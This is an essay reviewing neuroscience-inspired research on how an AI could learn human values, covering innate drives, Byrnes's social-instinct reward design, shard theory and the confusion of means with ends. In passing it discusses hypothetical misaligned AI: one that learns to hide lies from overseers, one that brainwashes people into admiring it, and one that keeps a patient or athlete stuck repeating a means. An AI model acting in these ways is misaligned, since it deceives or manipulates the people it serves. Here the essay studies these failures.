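| Seeking | Drives exploration and enables the other systems | Dopamine circuits of the midbrain and nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Directs attacks at a particular threat | Parts of the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey |
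| Fear | Makes an animal freeze, and later flee | Other parts of the same three regions |
| Lust | Drives courtship and mating | Parts of the hypothalamus |
| Care | Produces tenderness, above all towards offspring | Part of the hypothalamus, and the oxytocin system |
| Panic/grief | Causes distress at separation, which drives animals towards company | Periaqueductal grey, septal area and anterior cingulate cortex |
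| Play | Builds friendships and skills through mock fights | Uncertain, but includes the middle of the thalamus |

The periaqueductal grey is in the brainstem, and most of the other regions also lie beneath the cortex. Panksepp held that living species differ less in these regions than in the cortex.

Sarma and Hay hope that shared drives will make human conflicts easier to resolve than they look. In their example, one friend wants an Indian restaurant and the other an Italian one, but the first likes spicy food and the second likes noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. This approach may well work for choosing a restaurant, but a shared drive can also cause a conflict, as when two brothers both want their father's throne.

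### Why a better guess needs fewer examples

Sarma and Hay use the example of a household robot to show what an AI can get wrong if it knows too little about human values. The robot might correctly work out that the family dog is nutritious, but fail to recognise what the dog means to the family and serve it for dinner. A short calculation shows how a better starting guess about those values would help.

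Suppose the robot considers two explanations of why a woman keeps an animal: for company or for meat. If she keeps it for company, there is an 80% chance that she will stroke it on any given evening, and if she keeps it for meat, the chance is 20%. By Bayes' rule, each evening on which she strokes it multiplies the odds in favour of company by $0.8/0.2 = 4$. After $n$ such evenings,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times 4^n.$$

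Suppose the robot has to be 99% sure before it rules out cooking the animal. A robot that has no information about mammals might give affection for another species a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and would need seven evenings to become sure enough. A robot that starts from a list of drives that includes care might give the same motive a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and would need only three. Sarma and Hay argue that learning from fewer examples is safer, because an AI that acts while it learns can do harm before it has learned enough. They add that a good starting guess may make some methods practical that would otherwise require too much computation.

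A robot that starts with a confident but wrong guess can still learn the truth, but it takes longer. If the woman is a farmer and the animal is a pig, the second robot needs five evenings on which she doesn't stroke it to become 99% sure that she keeps it for meat. The first robot was that sure from the start. Sarma and Hay mention that some farm animals play both roles.

A learner could not tell which of two explanations was correct if both predicted the same behaviour. Each observation would multiply the odds by 1, so odds of 4 to 1 would stay at 4 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann's rational and anti-rational pairs predict the same behaviour in this way. A list of mammalian drives could still make it very unlikely that anyone wants their children to suffer, but using the list this way would be a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

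The list also doesn't specify how strong each drive is or what satisfies it. For example, the seeking drive could lead the smoker to cigarettes or to a library. Sarma and Hay suggest applying inverse reinforcement learning to large collections of videos and comparing the goals it infers for humans, other mammals and other animals. This would test whether human values have a mammalian part, but it would face all the difficulties of inferring goals from behaviour.

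### Whether emotions are innate

The proposal assumes that Panksepp's systems exist, which some leading emotion researchers dispute. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, describe views ranging from Panksepp's, that emotions come from programs conserved by evolution, to the view that people mostly construct emotions through social inference, for which they cite Lisa Feldman Barrett and Joseph LeDoux. LeDoux distinguishes the circuits that detect threats and trigger defensive reactions from the processes that produce the conscious feeling of fear, so a rat that freezes may not be afraid in the way a person is. Barrett thinks the animal research may rest on questionable interpretations of studies that don't generalise well and use methods of uncertain reliability.

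Someone whose heart is racing may experience it as attraction or as the result of climbing the stairs, depending on what she believes about her situation. If emotions are generally constructed this way, "rage" and "grief" are partly concepts that a culture teaches, and an AI that looked for seven universal systems would be looking for the wrong things. It could still assume that people prefer pleasant states to unpleasant ones, since Barrett's own work treats pleasantness as a basic dimension of feeling. But that starting guess is much less informative, because it would not distinguish the woman with the dog from the farmer, who may also find her animals pleasant.

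Sarma, Hay and Safron respond that researchers should check the science before anyone builds AI on it. They propose a project to identify "linchpin" findings, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work, and to replicate those first. Findings that support theories of emotion are among their first candidates. Researchers would nominate studies on a wiki and debate them, perhaps with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds until they approach agreement. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), the same three researchers report opening a project on the Open Science Framework, a website for sharing research, to collect nominations.

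Replicating studies seems sensible before relying on a literature in which even the brain scans are often unreliable. Replication can settle whether activity in a circuit makes a rat freeze, but much of the disagreement between LeDoux and Panksepp is about whether to call the rat afraid, which replication can't settle. Sarma and colleagues accept that replication suits only some questions, and want experts to identify the most important controversies and try to resolve them by discussion.

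The 2018 paper also divides values differently, separating reward systems that all mammals share from those with human elaborations, such as storytelling, gift giving and belonging to a group, and putting the products of deliberation and culture in a third category. This is an improvement because a list limited to what all mammals share would omit some values that may be both innate and unique to humans. But someone still has to explain how an innate system could respond to a story or a gift.

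### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts with more or less random connections and learns everything it represents during a person's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules that the genes specify. In his account, it holds the brain's reward function, which supplies the rewards the learning subsystem learns from.

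Suppose the smoker's doctor sees her with a cigarette and she feels ashamed. The shame is partly an innate reaction, but her hypothalamus contains no concept of a doctor. Her genes could not have specified which neurons would represent doctors, because that depends on what she learned and when. Something has to connect the learned concept to the innate reaction. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and proposes four ingredients for a solution.

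1. *Innate detectors.* The brainstem detects some simple patterns without learning, such as the way a spider scuttles. These detectors are crude, so a centipede may set off the spider detector and a motionless spider may not. Others respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking, and together they switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person".
2. *Predictors.* Circuits mostly in the striatum and amygdala learn which thoughts tend to accompany an innate reaction, and can then set it off themselves. This is why someone jumps when a friend tells her that there is a spider behind her.
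3. *Control of attention.* When the brainstem detects a spider, it also pulls attention towards it. Otherwise, a person who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared might learn to fear Taylor Swift.
4. *Reading other people's feelings.* When the signal for another person switches on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is therefore probably the other person's. If Zoe looks stressed, a predictor that learned from one's own stress now responds to hers.

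The fourth ingredient lets the steering subsystem react to another person's feelings without any concept of who that person is. Byrnes thinks the subsystem can't react directly to what the person sees or believes. For example, it has innate signals for pleasure and pain but none for saxophones, so it makes no difference to the subsystem if Zoe is looking at a saxophone.

### From compassion to approval

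Byrnes uses these ingredients to sketch a "compassion / spite circuit". In a simplified form, the reward $r$ that a person gets from another's feelings is

$$r = f \times a \times p,$$

where $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, $a$ is how important the encounter feels, and $f$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Suppose someone is in pain, with $p = -2$, and let $a = 1$. If she is a friend ($f = 1$), the reward is −2, which is compassion. If she is an enemy ($f = -1$), it is +2, which is schadenfreude. If she is a friend and also the boss, $a$ might be 3 and the reward −6.

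The same circuit may explain why people want others to like them. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and someone who does this is usually thinking about the person she is greeting. People therefore learn to seek the pleasure that others take in them. Byrnes thinks this desire for approval is central to both seeking status and following norms.

He acknowledges that parts of this are speculative. He regards the division into two subsystems as "rock-solid", is fairly confident of the four ingredients, and calls the particular circuits oversimplified at best. He guesses that the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies are in the hypothalamus, but he doesn't know. As an experiment, he suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each destination in turn.

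Byrnes cites some animal evidence that fits his proposed circuit. In a study by Bartal and colleagues (2014), rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they were friendly towards. He admits that the circuit isn't needed to explain this, because rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to spite rats they dislike.

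Byrnes's account depends less on Panksepp's list than Sarma and Hay's does. In *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he writes that nobody expects each innate circuit to correspond to one English word for an emotion. Even if Barrett is right that people construct shame from learned concepts, an innate circuit could still make other people's displeasure unpleasant. She and Byrnes would disagree mainly about how specific such circuits are.

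### What is known of the circuits

Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, collected further evidence for Byrnes's account in an essay for Asterisk. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if the cortex is a fairly uniform learning machine and the detailed instructions from evolution are elsewhere, although many cell types in those regions presumably do other jobs, such as controlling breathing.

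Two laboratories have found brain circuits for particular social needs. Catherine Dulac's group identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help to make isolation unpleasant. A lonely mouse seeks company and interacts more than usual when it finds some. The need for company therefore seems to work rather like thirst, in that a deficit builds up and reducing it is rewarding. David Anderson's group found other hypothalamic neurons that combine a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. Researchers have also found circuits for laughter in tickled rats. Byrnes thinks the rule behind laughter is to laugh at mild signs of danger when one is basically safe, and that people later learn to apply it to jokes.

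Songbirds provide evidence that an innate drive can use something the animal has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so it performs the song without revising it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals.

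This evidence makes it plausible that animals have detailed innate social drives, but it doesn't show that people have the compassion / spite circuit. The mouse circuits concern a mouse's own loneliness and its own mating, whereas compassion requires a reward that depends on how someone else feels. Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it now would, to some extent, mean searching without knowing exactly what to look for.

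### Following a gradient

In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) look for the origin of values long before the first mammals. Taxis is movement towards or away from something, as when a worm crawls towards the smell of food. They suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved from the signals that guide such movement, and that animals later began to navigate their internal states in the same way, moving towards better states of the body. Their proposal builds on Shenhav's affective gradient hypothesis.

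They propose that the signal measures proportional change. If $\gamma(\mathbf{z})$ is the density of an attractive substance at position $\mathbf{z}$, the signal at time $t$ is approximately

$$r(t) = \frac{d}{dt}\log \gamma(\mathbf{z}(t)).$$

When the density doubles, whether from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20, the signal adds up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A worm that stays where the density is 20 gets no signal.

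An AI that promoted this signal would make the same mistake as one that promoted relief from thirst. The signals add up to zero over a round trip through an unchanging landscape, so the AI would be indifferent between leaving the worm at its food and taking it away for an hour before bringing it back. Presumably the landscape $\gamma$ is what matters to the worm, and the signal only shows the direction in which $\gamma$ increases.

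Sennesh and Ramstead want to begin with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons whose connections researchers have fully mapped. In mice and people, behaviour reflects learned predictions as well as current needs, which makes the landscape hard to infer. The worm can link cues that occur together but apparently not cues separated in time, so its movements should reflect its current situation. The paper describes a simulation that could test this but doesn't report running it.

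Sennesh and Ramstead argue that an AI aligned with people must represent how people feel and the bodily facts that those feelings depend on, and that this might help overcome results like Armstrong and Mindermann's. It might help if one assumes that animals move towards what is good for them. Evolutionary history makes that assumption reasonable for a worm moving towards food, but less reasonable for a smoker going to buy cigarettes. Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that a model of people would need many more dimensions, including associations over time and an understanding of other minds.

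### Giving an AI drives of its own

Sennesh and Ramstead want an AI to model people's feelings, but Byrnes has a different main aim. In *Two paths forward*, he distinguishes "controlled" AI, whose designers decide what it should try to do, from "social-instinct" AI, whose designers give it edited versions of the drives that make people kind. Value learning belongs to the first path, because the designers give the AI a specific goal, which is to learn and promote what people value. On the second path, the designers would trust the AI because they understand the drives that produced its goals, much as one might trust a person with a good character. Byrnes recommends working on both paths but is more optimistic about the second.

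An AI of the second kind would have its own values rather than the smoker's. These would include caring about her, but it would still have to find out what she wants and decide what to do about the cigarettes. Sarma and Hay don't separate these two aims, since they treat mammalian values both as a first guess about people and as the AI's own initial goals. The difference matters a lot for a drive such as rage, which an AI has to know about to understand people but should not have itself.

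Byrnes's recent work is about how to write the reward function for such an AI. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that rewards based only on visible behaviour are dangerous. A programmer who punishes an AI for lying can punish only the lies she discovers, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught. Human compassion seems to work even when nobody is watching. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being offering him a bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that vaporises billions of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he would refuse, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

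If harming absent people never brings external punishment, ordinary reinforcement learning should eventually remove such a feeling. Byrnes suggests that it persists because the predictor that recognises other people learns only while a person is present, though it still responds to thoughts about people when nobody is there. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to betray friends who are out of sight.

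The post also explains why having a drive is different from valuing what it rewards. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although their innate reward function would favour taking it. An alcoholic may even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, to bring his rewards in line with his judgment. A value learner that recovered a smoker's innate drives exactly would find one that favours nicotine, but it would need another source to learn that she wants to quit.

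A commenter suggested that reward might be evidence of what is valuable, as sight is evidence of what is in front of us. An agent that understood its rewards this way would hesitate to do anything irreversible, in case the evidence was misleading. Byrnes replied that a reward function is just whatever plays a certain role in a learning algorithm, and that how the trained agent regards it depends on the details. He also doubts that people see their own drives as evidence of value. The disulfiram case seems to support him on reward functions in general, but the alcoholic does treat his craving for a drink as a poor guide to what is good for him, which is closer to the commenter's view.

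### Aggression and status

People's innate drives also lead them to bully, gloat and fight for rank. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four kinds of reward that he thinks come from one mechanism. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant, and Approval Reward makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. The other two reverse the sign for enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes their suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people pick fights. Byrnes would give an AI Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out the other two.

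It may be hard to remove some drives without affecting others. In the equation above, compassion and spite are the same circuit with a different sign for $f$. An engineer could prevent $f$ from becoming negative, but the AI might then also care about the pleasure of a man who tortures people. Byrnes believes the drives are at least partly separable, but he expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Other good and bad drives might be inseparable.

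Status-seeking is a more awkward case because Byrnes wants to keep the drive that he thinks produces it, Approval Reward. He lists status-seeking among the human traits that an AI probably shouldn't have, and an AI that craved admiration might brainwash people into admiring it. But an AI with only Sympathy Reward would try to maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because it also leads people to respect others' preferences and take pride in being honest.

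Byrnes has gone back and forth on this and presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people are honest because they might get caught, and a superintelligent AI would know it would never get caught. The optimist answers that people also take pride in being honest when nobody is watching. Some even care how they would look to a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. The pessimist replies that such pride needs occasional support from real approval and shame, and that people with unchecked power often go astray. The optimist hopes that engineers could adjust whatever mechanism makes this support necessary. No one understands the mechanism well enough to say who is right.

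Designers would also have to control whom the AI cares about. Humans feel for family members and not for bacteria, with many cases in between. If the AI's detectors were too narrow, it would be indifferent to people, and if they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

### Timing and capabilities

The science may arrive too late. Marblestone thinks that testing Byrnes's theory would require large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and probably take "more than a few years" even then. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes assumes that a company has already built a powerful brain-like AI and is asking him what reward function to give it, and that others can build one within a year or two at most. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, but he would still rather have an answer ready. He also hopes that a partial answer would help, since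 20% of the circuitry might account for 80% of people's social intuitions. He released a third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) as a preprint in May.

The work might also apply to the wrong kind of AI. Byrnes expects that large language models won't scale to true general intelligence and that researchers will converge on something more like the brain. Marblestone acknowledges that if this is wrong, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety. The objection is weaker against Sarma and Hay's proposal, because an AI of any design could use a better starting guess about what people value, though the guess would still have to be ready in time.

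Others worry that research on the brain's algorithms will help people build powerful AI sooner. This is plausible. In their 2018 paper, Sarma and colleagues recommend simulating the nervous systems of worms, flies and zebrafish, present this as a possible path to powerful AI, and say that safety research must therefore proceed in parallel.

Byrnes's best reply is that how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding are separate questions. He studies the second, and his 2026 scenario assumes that someone else has already answered the first. Knowing why people feel compassion might help developers make an AI kinder without making it more capable. But the two questions aren't fully separate. Marblestone points out that evolution also supplied rewards for play and exploration, which help animals acquire skills, and he considers training signals the least explored ingredient of modern AI. Someone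 who discovered how these rewards work could use them to build a more capable AI that has no compassion.

### The same drives in different people

Young songbirds of the same species may share a drive to copy their elders, but two birds with different tutors will sing different songs. Byrnes describes how people with the same innate circuit could similarly develop different values. He imagines a woman called Phoebe who hardly reacts when she sees someone across a room, but reacts strongly when someone looks her in the eye. Her circuit is active mostly when other people are thinking about her, so she grows up wanting admiration more than other people's happiness. Someone with the same circuit who more readily noticed people at a distance might become more compassionate.

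Upbringing matters too. People who grow up in very different cultures and religions reach systematically different views about what makes a good life, presumably with much the same drives. But Byrnes thinks people often exaggerate what upbringing can do by itself. Some attempts to raise wolves and chimpanzees lovingly from birth have ended in serious injuries. He also sees no obvious connection between intelligence and goodness, and contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he considers an all-round good person, with the physicist William Shockley.

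Byrnes offers no guarantee that an AI with human drives would turn out well. We could predict its behaviour from ours if it were like us in every respect, but it will have a different body, a different childhood and perhaps ten times as many neurons. Its designers would therefore need to know exactly how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Byrnes says that explaining this would take a whole textbook, which nobody has written.

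To infer a particular person's values from innate drives, a value learner also needs an account of how experience shapes those values. Suppose a smoker and her brother grew up in the same house with the same need for company and approval. She started smoking to fit in with her friends, who smoked. His friends ran, and he has never touched a cigarette. An AI that knew only their drives could not tell which of them would be grateful for a packet of cigarettes, or that the sister now thinks of herself as someone who has quit.

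## Values as learned concepts

To form an idea of herself as someone who has quit, the smoker had to learn what cigarettes are, what quitting is, and what people think of those who manage it. Several researchers believe that most adult values are learned concepts like this one. Innate rewards may have trained these values but are distinct from them, and an AI would have to look for the values in what a person has learned.

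### A definition in three steps

Sotala was dissatisfied with the economist's concept of preference because it describes what someone chooses but not why. He mentions a test in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know that they will get the treats from the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five. An observer who took this at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

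His own definition starts with evolution. Animals can't observe how many descendants they will leave, so they can't pursue that goal directly. They pursue rewards instead, and evolution selects the reward function. The best one is

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_e[F(h)],$$

where $e$ is an environment the animal might live in, $h$ is everything that happens to an animal with reward function $r$ in that environment, and $F(h)$ is its reproductive fitness. Singh and colleagues (2009) simulated agents that could do nothing useful for their fitness in the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them during this "childhood" for learning simple skills that they would need later. This may be why children enjoy play that earns them nothing.

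The second step concerns concepts. Suppose that an animal gets a reward in one situation, and that a single action leads there from any of four others. Sotala expects its brain to group those four under one concept, and to treat that concept as similar to the rewarded situation. He cites a program by the company DeepMind that had learned to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the program represented some screens that looked different as similar because they promised similar scores, and kept apart some that looked alike but promised different ones. (This is evidence about an artificial network, though one that learned from reward.)

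He then suggests that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". The feelings attached to these concepts encode at least part of the brain's value function, its learned estimate of future reward. Feelings behave somewhat like this. They change with circumstances, as when someone walking alone at night finds a familiar shortcut repellent. They also spread backwards, from an outcome to the situations that might lead to it. A person who turns down trips to the zoo for fear of snakes may become anxious about zoos in general, and then about any occasion when someone might invite her to one.

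### Landowners and aircraft

American law once held that a landowner controlled the space above his land to an indefinite height. Under that rule, every aeroplane flight across the country would have trespassed on thousands of farms. Congress therefore declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946.

An AI that knew only people's preferences would have known that landowners wanted their property to extend upwards forever, but it could not have worked out how much they would mind a change to that rule. On Sotala's account, owning land is attractive because of the benefits that controlling it has brought people, presumably including crops, privacy and safety from intruders. A plane flying just above a barn could threaten these benefits, but a plane at ten thousand feet threatens hardly any of them, so the law could redefine ownership to allow high flights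 without taking much from anyone.

To reason like this, the AI would first map a person's sources of reward, then her concepts and the feelings attached to them. If it was unsure about an unfamiliar scenario, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living in it, and from that, how she would come to feel about it. This method gives a sensible answer about aeroplanes but a worrying one about a first cigarette, since nicotine is rewarding and many people who start smoking come to value it.

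To stop the AI from rewriting people's minds, Sotala also requires it to check whether a person's present values approve of what it is about to do. This safeguard would presumably stop the AI from getting people addicted too. But he would let the AI nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy if their present values allow it, and someone who is easily persuaded might allow a lot of this.

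He concedes that his framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It can describe the smoker's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a smoker, but it does not fully explain why she buys cigarettes anyway.

Sotala also distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal when the original reward stops, from intrinsic values, which keep it. This is in tension with defining values through a value function, because a value function is an estimate that learners revise, so intrinsic values should fade too. Suppose a boy values honesty because his parents praised him for it, and the stored value is 1. After he leaves home, nobody praises him for it. If each unrewarded occasion halves the value, it will be about 0.001 after ten. If he is still honest at forty, something other than the praise must have maintained the value.

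### The critic, shards and words

Later accounts of learned values differ over what that something is. One uses a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an *actor* chooses what to do and a *critic* estimates the expected reward and trains the actor. In this account, human preferences are largely the estimates of a critic in the brain, for abstract ideas as well as for food. When someone says she values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers the release of dopamine. A person's honesty would then last only as long as approval, or some other reward, occasionally confirmed the critic's estimate of its value.

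This would let AI designers build an AI with a critic, get it to think about helping people, and turn up the value of whatever it was thinking about. But the direct evidence comes mostly from animals making simple predictions, such as that food will follow a light.

One reader objected that a critic that responded to ideas could reward itself for daydreaming. A possible answer is that an animal that spends the afternoon imagining meat will still be hungry in the evening, so its critic learns to discount imagination. Heroin is a harder case because most people don't want it, even though it would be rewarding. Another reader argued that the actor, shaped by a lifetime of other experiences, keeps them away from it. The author replied that people who think heroin through also imagine withdrawal and squalor, which the critic rates very low. This seems right for people who do think it through.

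Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory* describes values as "shards" rather than as a single set of estimates. Shards are influences on decisions that rewards have strengthened and that become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile is rewarding, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends.

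The sight of a packet might activate one of the smoker's shards, and her doctor's waiting room might activate another. It would be a mistake to ask which shard gives the true value of smoking. Shard theory can also explain how a value outlasts its reward, because shards influence which experiences a person has. For example, her brother's liking for running may keep him away from parties where he would have learned to smoke.

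Critics want a more precise definition of a shard, including how many neurons make one up and whether a neuron can move from one shard to another. Some also think the theory repeats older work. In one account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, brain regions for fleeing, mating and so on send competing bids to the striatum, which selects the strongest. Pope and Turner's shards compete in much the same way. Another critic pointed out that political attitudes are partly heritable, even though the theory holds that genes specify only crude rewards. A defender answered that genes can affect how well or readily people learn, as they presumably do with mathematics, without specifying what people learn.

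Beren Millidge, who draws on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks that human values are mainly linguistic concepts in the cortex, and that people get them from their culture. The cortex learns by predicting what will come next, including what other people will say, and so it learns what they call good. Rewards then attach feelings to these concepts, but only loosely. People who have enough to eat and a safe home receive few strong innate rewards, which leaves them free to ask what they *should* do, and their culture has usually taught them an answer. Millidge suggests that the cortex can also send its own reward signals to the dopamine system. An honest person would then find honesty rewarding because they think it is good. Millidge calls his account speculative and expects much of the detail to be wrong.

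In his account, feelings also spread between ideas that people often hear together. Someone who likes one policy may come to like another because the same politicians always mention both, even if the two have no logical connection. Advertisers rely on the same effect when they repeatedly show cigarettes beside open roads and wild horses. An AI that learned a person's values from such associations would also learn the preferences that advertising had created.

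Byrnes would begin research with the innate circuits of the hypothalamus and brainstem, whereas Millidge would study the language areas and the parts of the frontal cortex that evaluate concepts. To decide between a critic and shards, researchers could measure how strongly the smoker's brain responds to the idea of quitting. If one measurement predicted what she did both at the kiosk and after seeing her doctor, that would favour a critic with a general estimate. If predicting her behaviour required a separate measurement in each setting, that would favour shards, although a critic that took enough context into account could produce the same result.

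Millidge's claim needs another kind of test. People could learn an unfamiliar custom only by hearing about it, with no reward or approval for following it. If breaking the custom later produced an error signal in their dopamine neurons, this would suggest that people can first learn a standard from their culture and that the reward system can begin responding to it afterwards. This test would be difficult to run in people because they get approval from so many sources, but something similar happens in songbirds.

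### A remembered song

A young male zebra finch copies the song he remembers from his tutor, and nobody feeds him for getting it right. *Correctness is its own reward* describes his problem as having to construct an internal reward function from that memory.

Researchers have traced part of the circuit. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* (Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues, 2014) examines an area called AIV, which receives signals from the bird's auditory cortex and sends signals to its dopamine neurons. Birds with damage to AIV learned their songs significantly worse. Neurons there responded quickly when the researchers played a disruptive sound while the bird was singing, but not when the bird was silent, so they were not just reacting to the noise. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* follows the circuit from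 the dopamine neurons to Area X, the part of the striatum that belongs to the song system.

Dopamine in Area X seems to be necessary for copying a tutor's song. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young finches imitated their tutors poorly after researchers depleted it. The same dopamine neurons are also essential when adult finches change their song in response to external reinforcement. A finch can therefore use the same neurons to learn both from comparing its song with a memory and from external reinforcement.

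Many of these experiments use bursts of noise, which birds might dislike regardless of the song they remember. Saravanan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, instead fitted Bengalese finches with headphones that played their own song back at a shifted pitch. A slightly higher note is hardly unpleasant in itself, and is wrong only compared with what the bird expects to hear. Finches with depleted dopamine adapted less well to the shift. Their pitch also fell over several days regardless of what they heard, so dopamine must affect song in other ways besides signaling errors.

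A dopamine burst still doesn't show directly what the bird is aiming for. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that bursts moved from later parts of the song towards its beginning as the song matured. When they suppressed dopamine at the beginning of the song in adults, the song gradually deteriorated. Someone who inferred the adult's values from his burst might conclude that he likes starting to sing, much as Schultz's monkeys seemed to care about tones.

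These experiments show that a brain can turn something it has learned into a standard that generates teaching signals. The honest man needs such a standard to stay honest without praise. The finch also seems to acquire his standard by listening, which fits Millidge's order of events better than Sotala's, although finches have no words. Researchers might discover a bird's standard by altering his song note by note and recording which changes produce an error signal.

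But finches have an innate drive to copy a song, and each has one fairly definite song to copy, whereas the smoker has many ideals, some of them vague. It would be a large step to conclude from the headphone experiment that she registers every cigarette as an error because she pictures herself as a non-smoker.

### Mistaking means for ends

If feelings encode a value function, they attach to means as well as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

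They prove that even slightly confusing reward with value can produce the worst possible result. Their example has three situations, which could describe the rower who hates training and hopes to enjoy winning. An ordinary week has a reward of 0, a week of training −1 and a week of winning, say, 101. Each ordinary week, she has a 1 in 98 chance of getting a place in a training camp. After a week there, she can either train for another week or race and win, then return to ordinary life. The best plan is to race every time. A full cycle then takes 100 weeks on average and brings a total reward of 100, or 1 per week.

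The value of a situation is how far ahead of that average she will be by the time she returns to ordinary life. Starting from the training camp, she can expect rewards of −1 and then 101. That is 100 over two weeks instead of the usual 2, so the camp's value is 98. Suppose an AI learns a mixture of 95% reward and 5% value.

| Situation | Reward | Value | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 0 | 0 | 0 |
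| Training | −1 | 98 | 3.95 |
| Winning | 101 | 100 | 100.95 |

The AI scores the full cycle at 104.9 per 100 weeks, or about 1.05 per week, and endless training at 3.95 per week. It therefore keeps her at the camp forever and never lets her race. Her true reward is −1 per week, the worst any plan could give her. With these numbers, even a 3% share of value would be enough to produce this result.

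The danger arises when people can rarely reach the end but can repeat the means as often as they like. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback, climbed a ladder on the way to a key, and stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. It has learned that resisting the urge for a minute is good, and a patient who recovers will leave, so it keeps asking for one more minute.

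They also show that a standard method of learning rewards from choices can cause this confusion. People may prefer one short episode to another partly because of where it leads. If the method assumes that they care only about what happens during the episode, the reward function it infers can actually be the value function.

Sotala could reply that his AI should treat feelings as estimates of value. It would choose whichever step leads to the most valued situation, without adding up the value of each week. At the camp, another week of training leads to a situation worth 98 and the race to one worth 100, so the AI would enter her in the race. This works if her estimates are accurate. Marklund and colleagues describe earlier work on a related quantity, the difference between an action's value and that of the best action. Agents that used the exact differences as rewards would still find the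 best plan, but agents that learned only approximate ones did badly. Feelings read from a brain would be very approximate. An AI that relied on her estimates would also struggle to discover better plans than hers, which was one reason for learning her reward function.

The other remedy is to separate the ends from the means. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

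$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is how good it is in itself, and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. Suppose that Miriam rates having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine will cut her risk from 40% to 10%. The impact of the vaccine is then $-1 - (-4) = 3$. If the sore arm is worth −0.5, the vaccine's total value is 2.5. An AI that took the whole 2.5 for reward might vaccinate her every week. One that knew her beliefs could subtract 3 and learn that she doesn't enjoy injections.

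The subtraction is only as accurate as the AI's knowledge of what she believes. If the AI thought she expected a reduction of 20 percentage points, it would calculate an impact of 2 and conclude that she likes needles.

### Cases nobody has met

The main purpose of de Font-Reaulx's formula is to predict how people would value things they have never encountered. For example, he would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one, so no observer could have learned this from his behaviour. He calls the problem of predicting such values the *value generalisation problem*. It becomes more serious as AI systems become more powerful, because they can create more situations in which nobody has ever made a choice.

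Statistical methods can predict some of what a person will value in unfamiliar situations. Spotify, for example, uses other listeners' tastes to predict which unfamiliar songs someone will like. But many situations are too personal for this method, and a new kind of catastrophe has no precedents to provide data.

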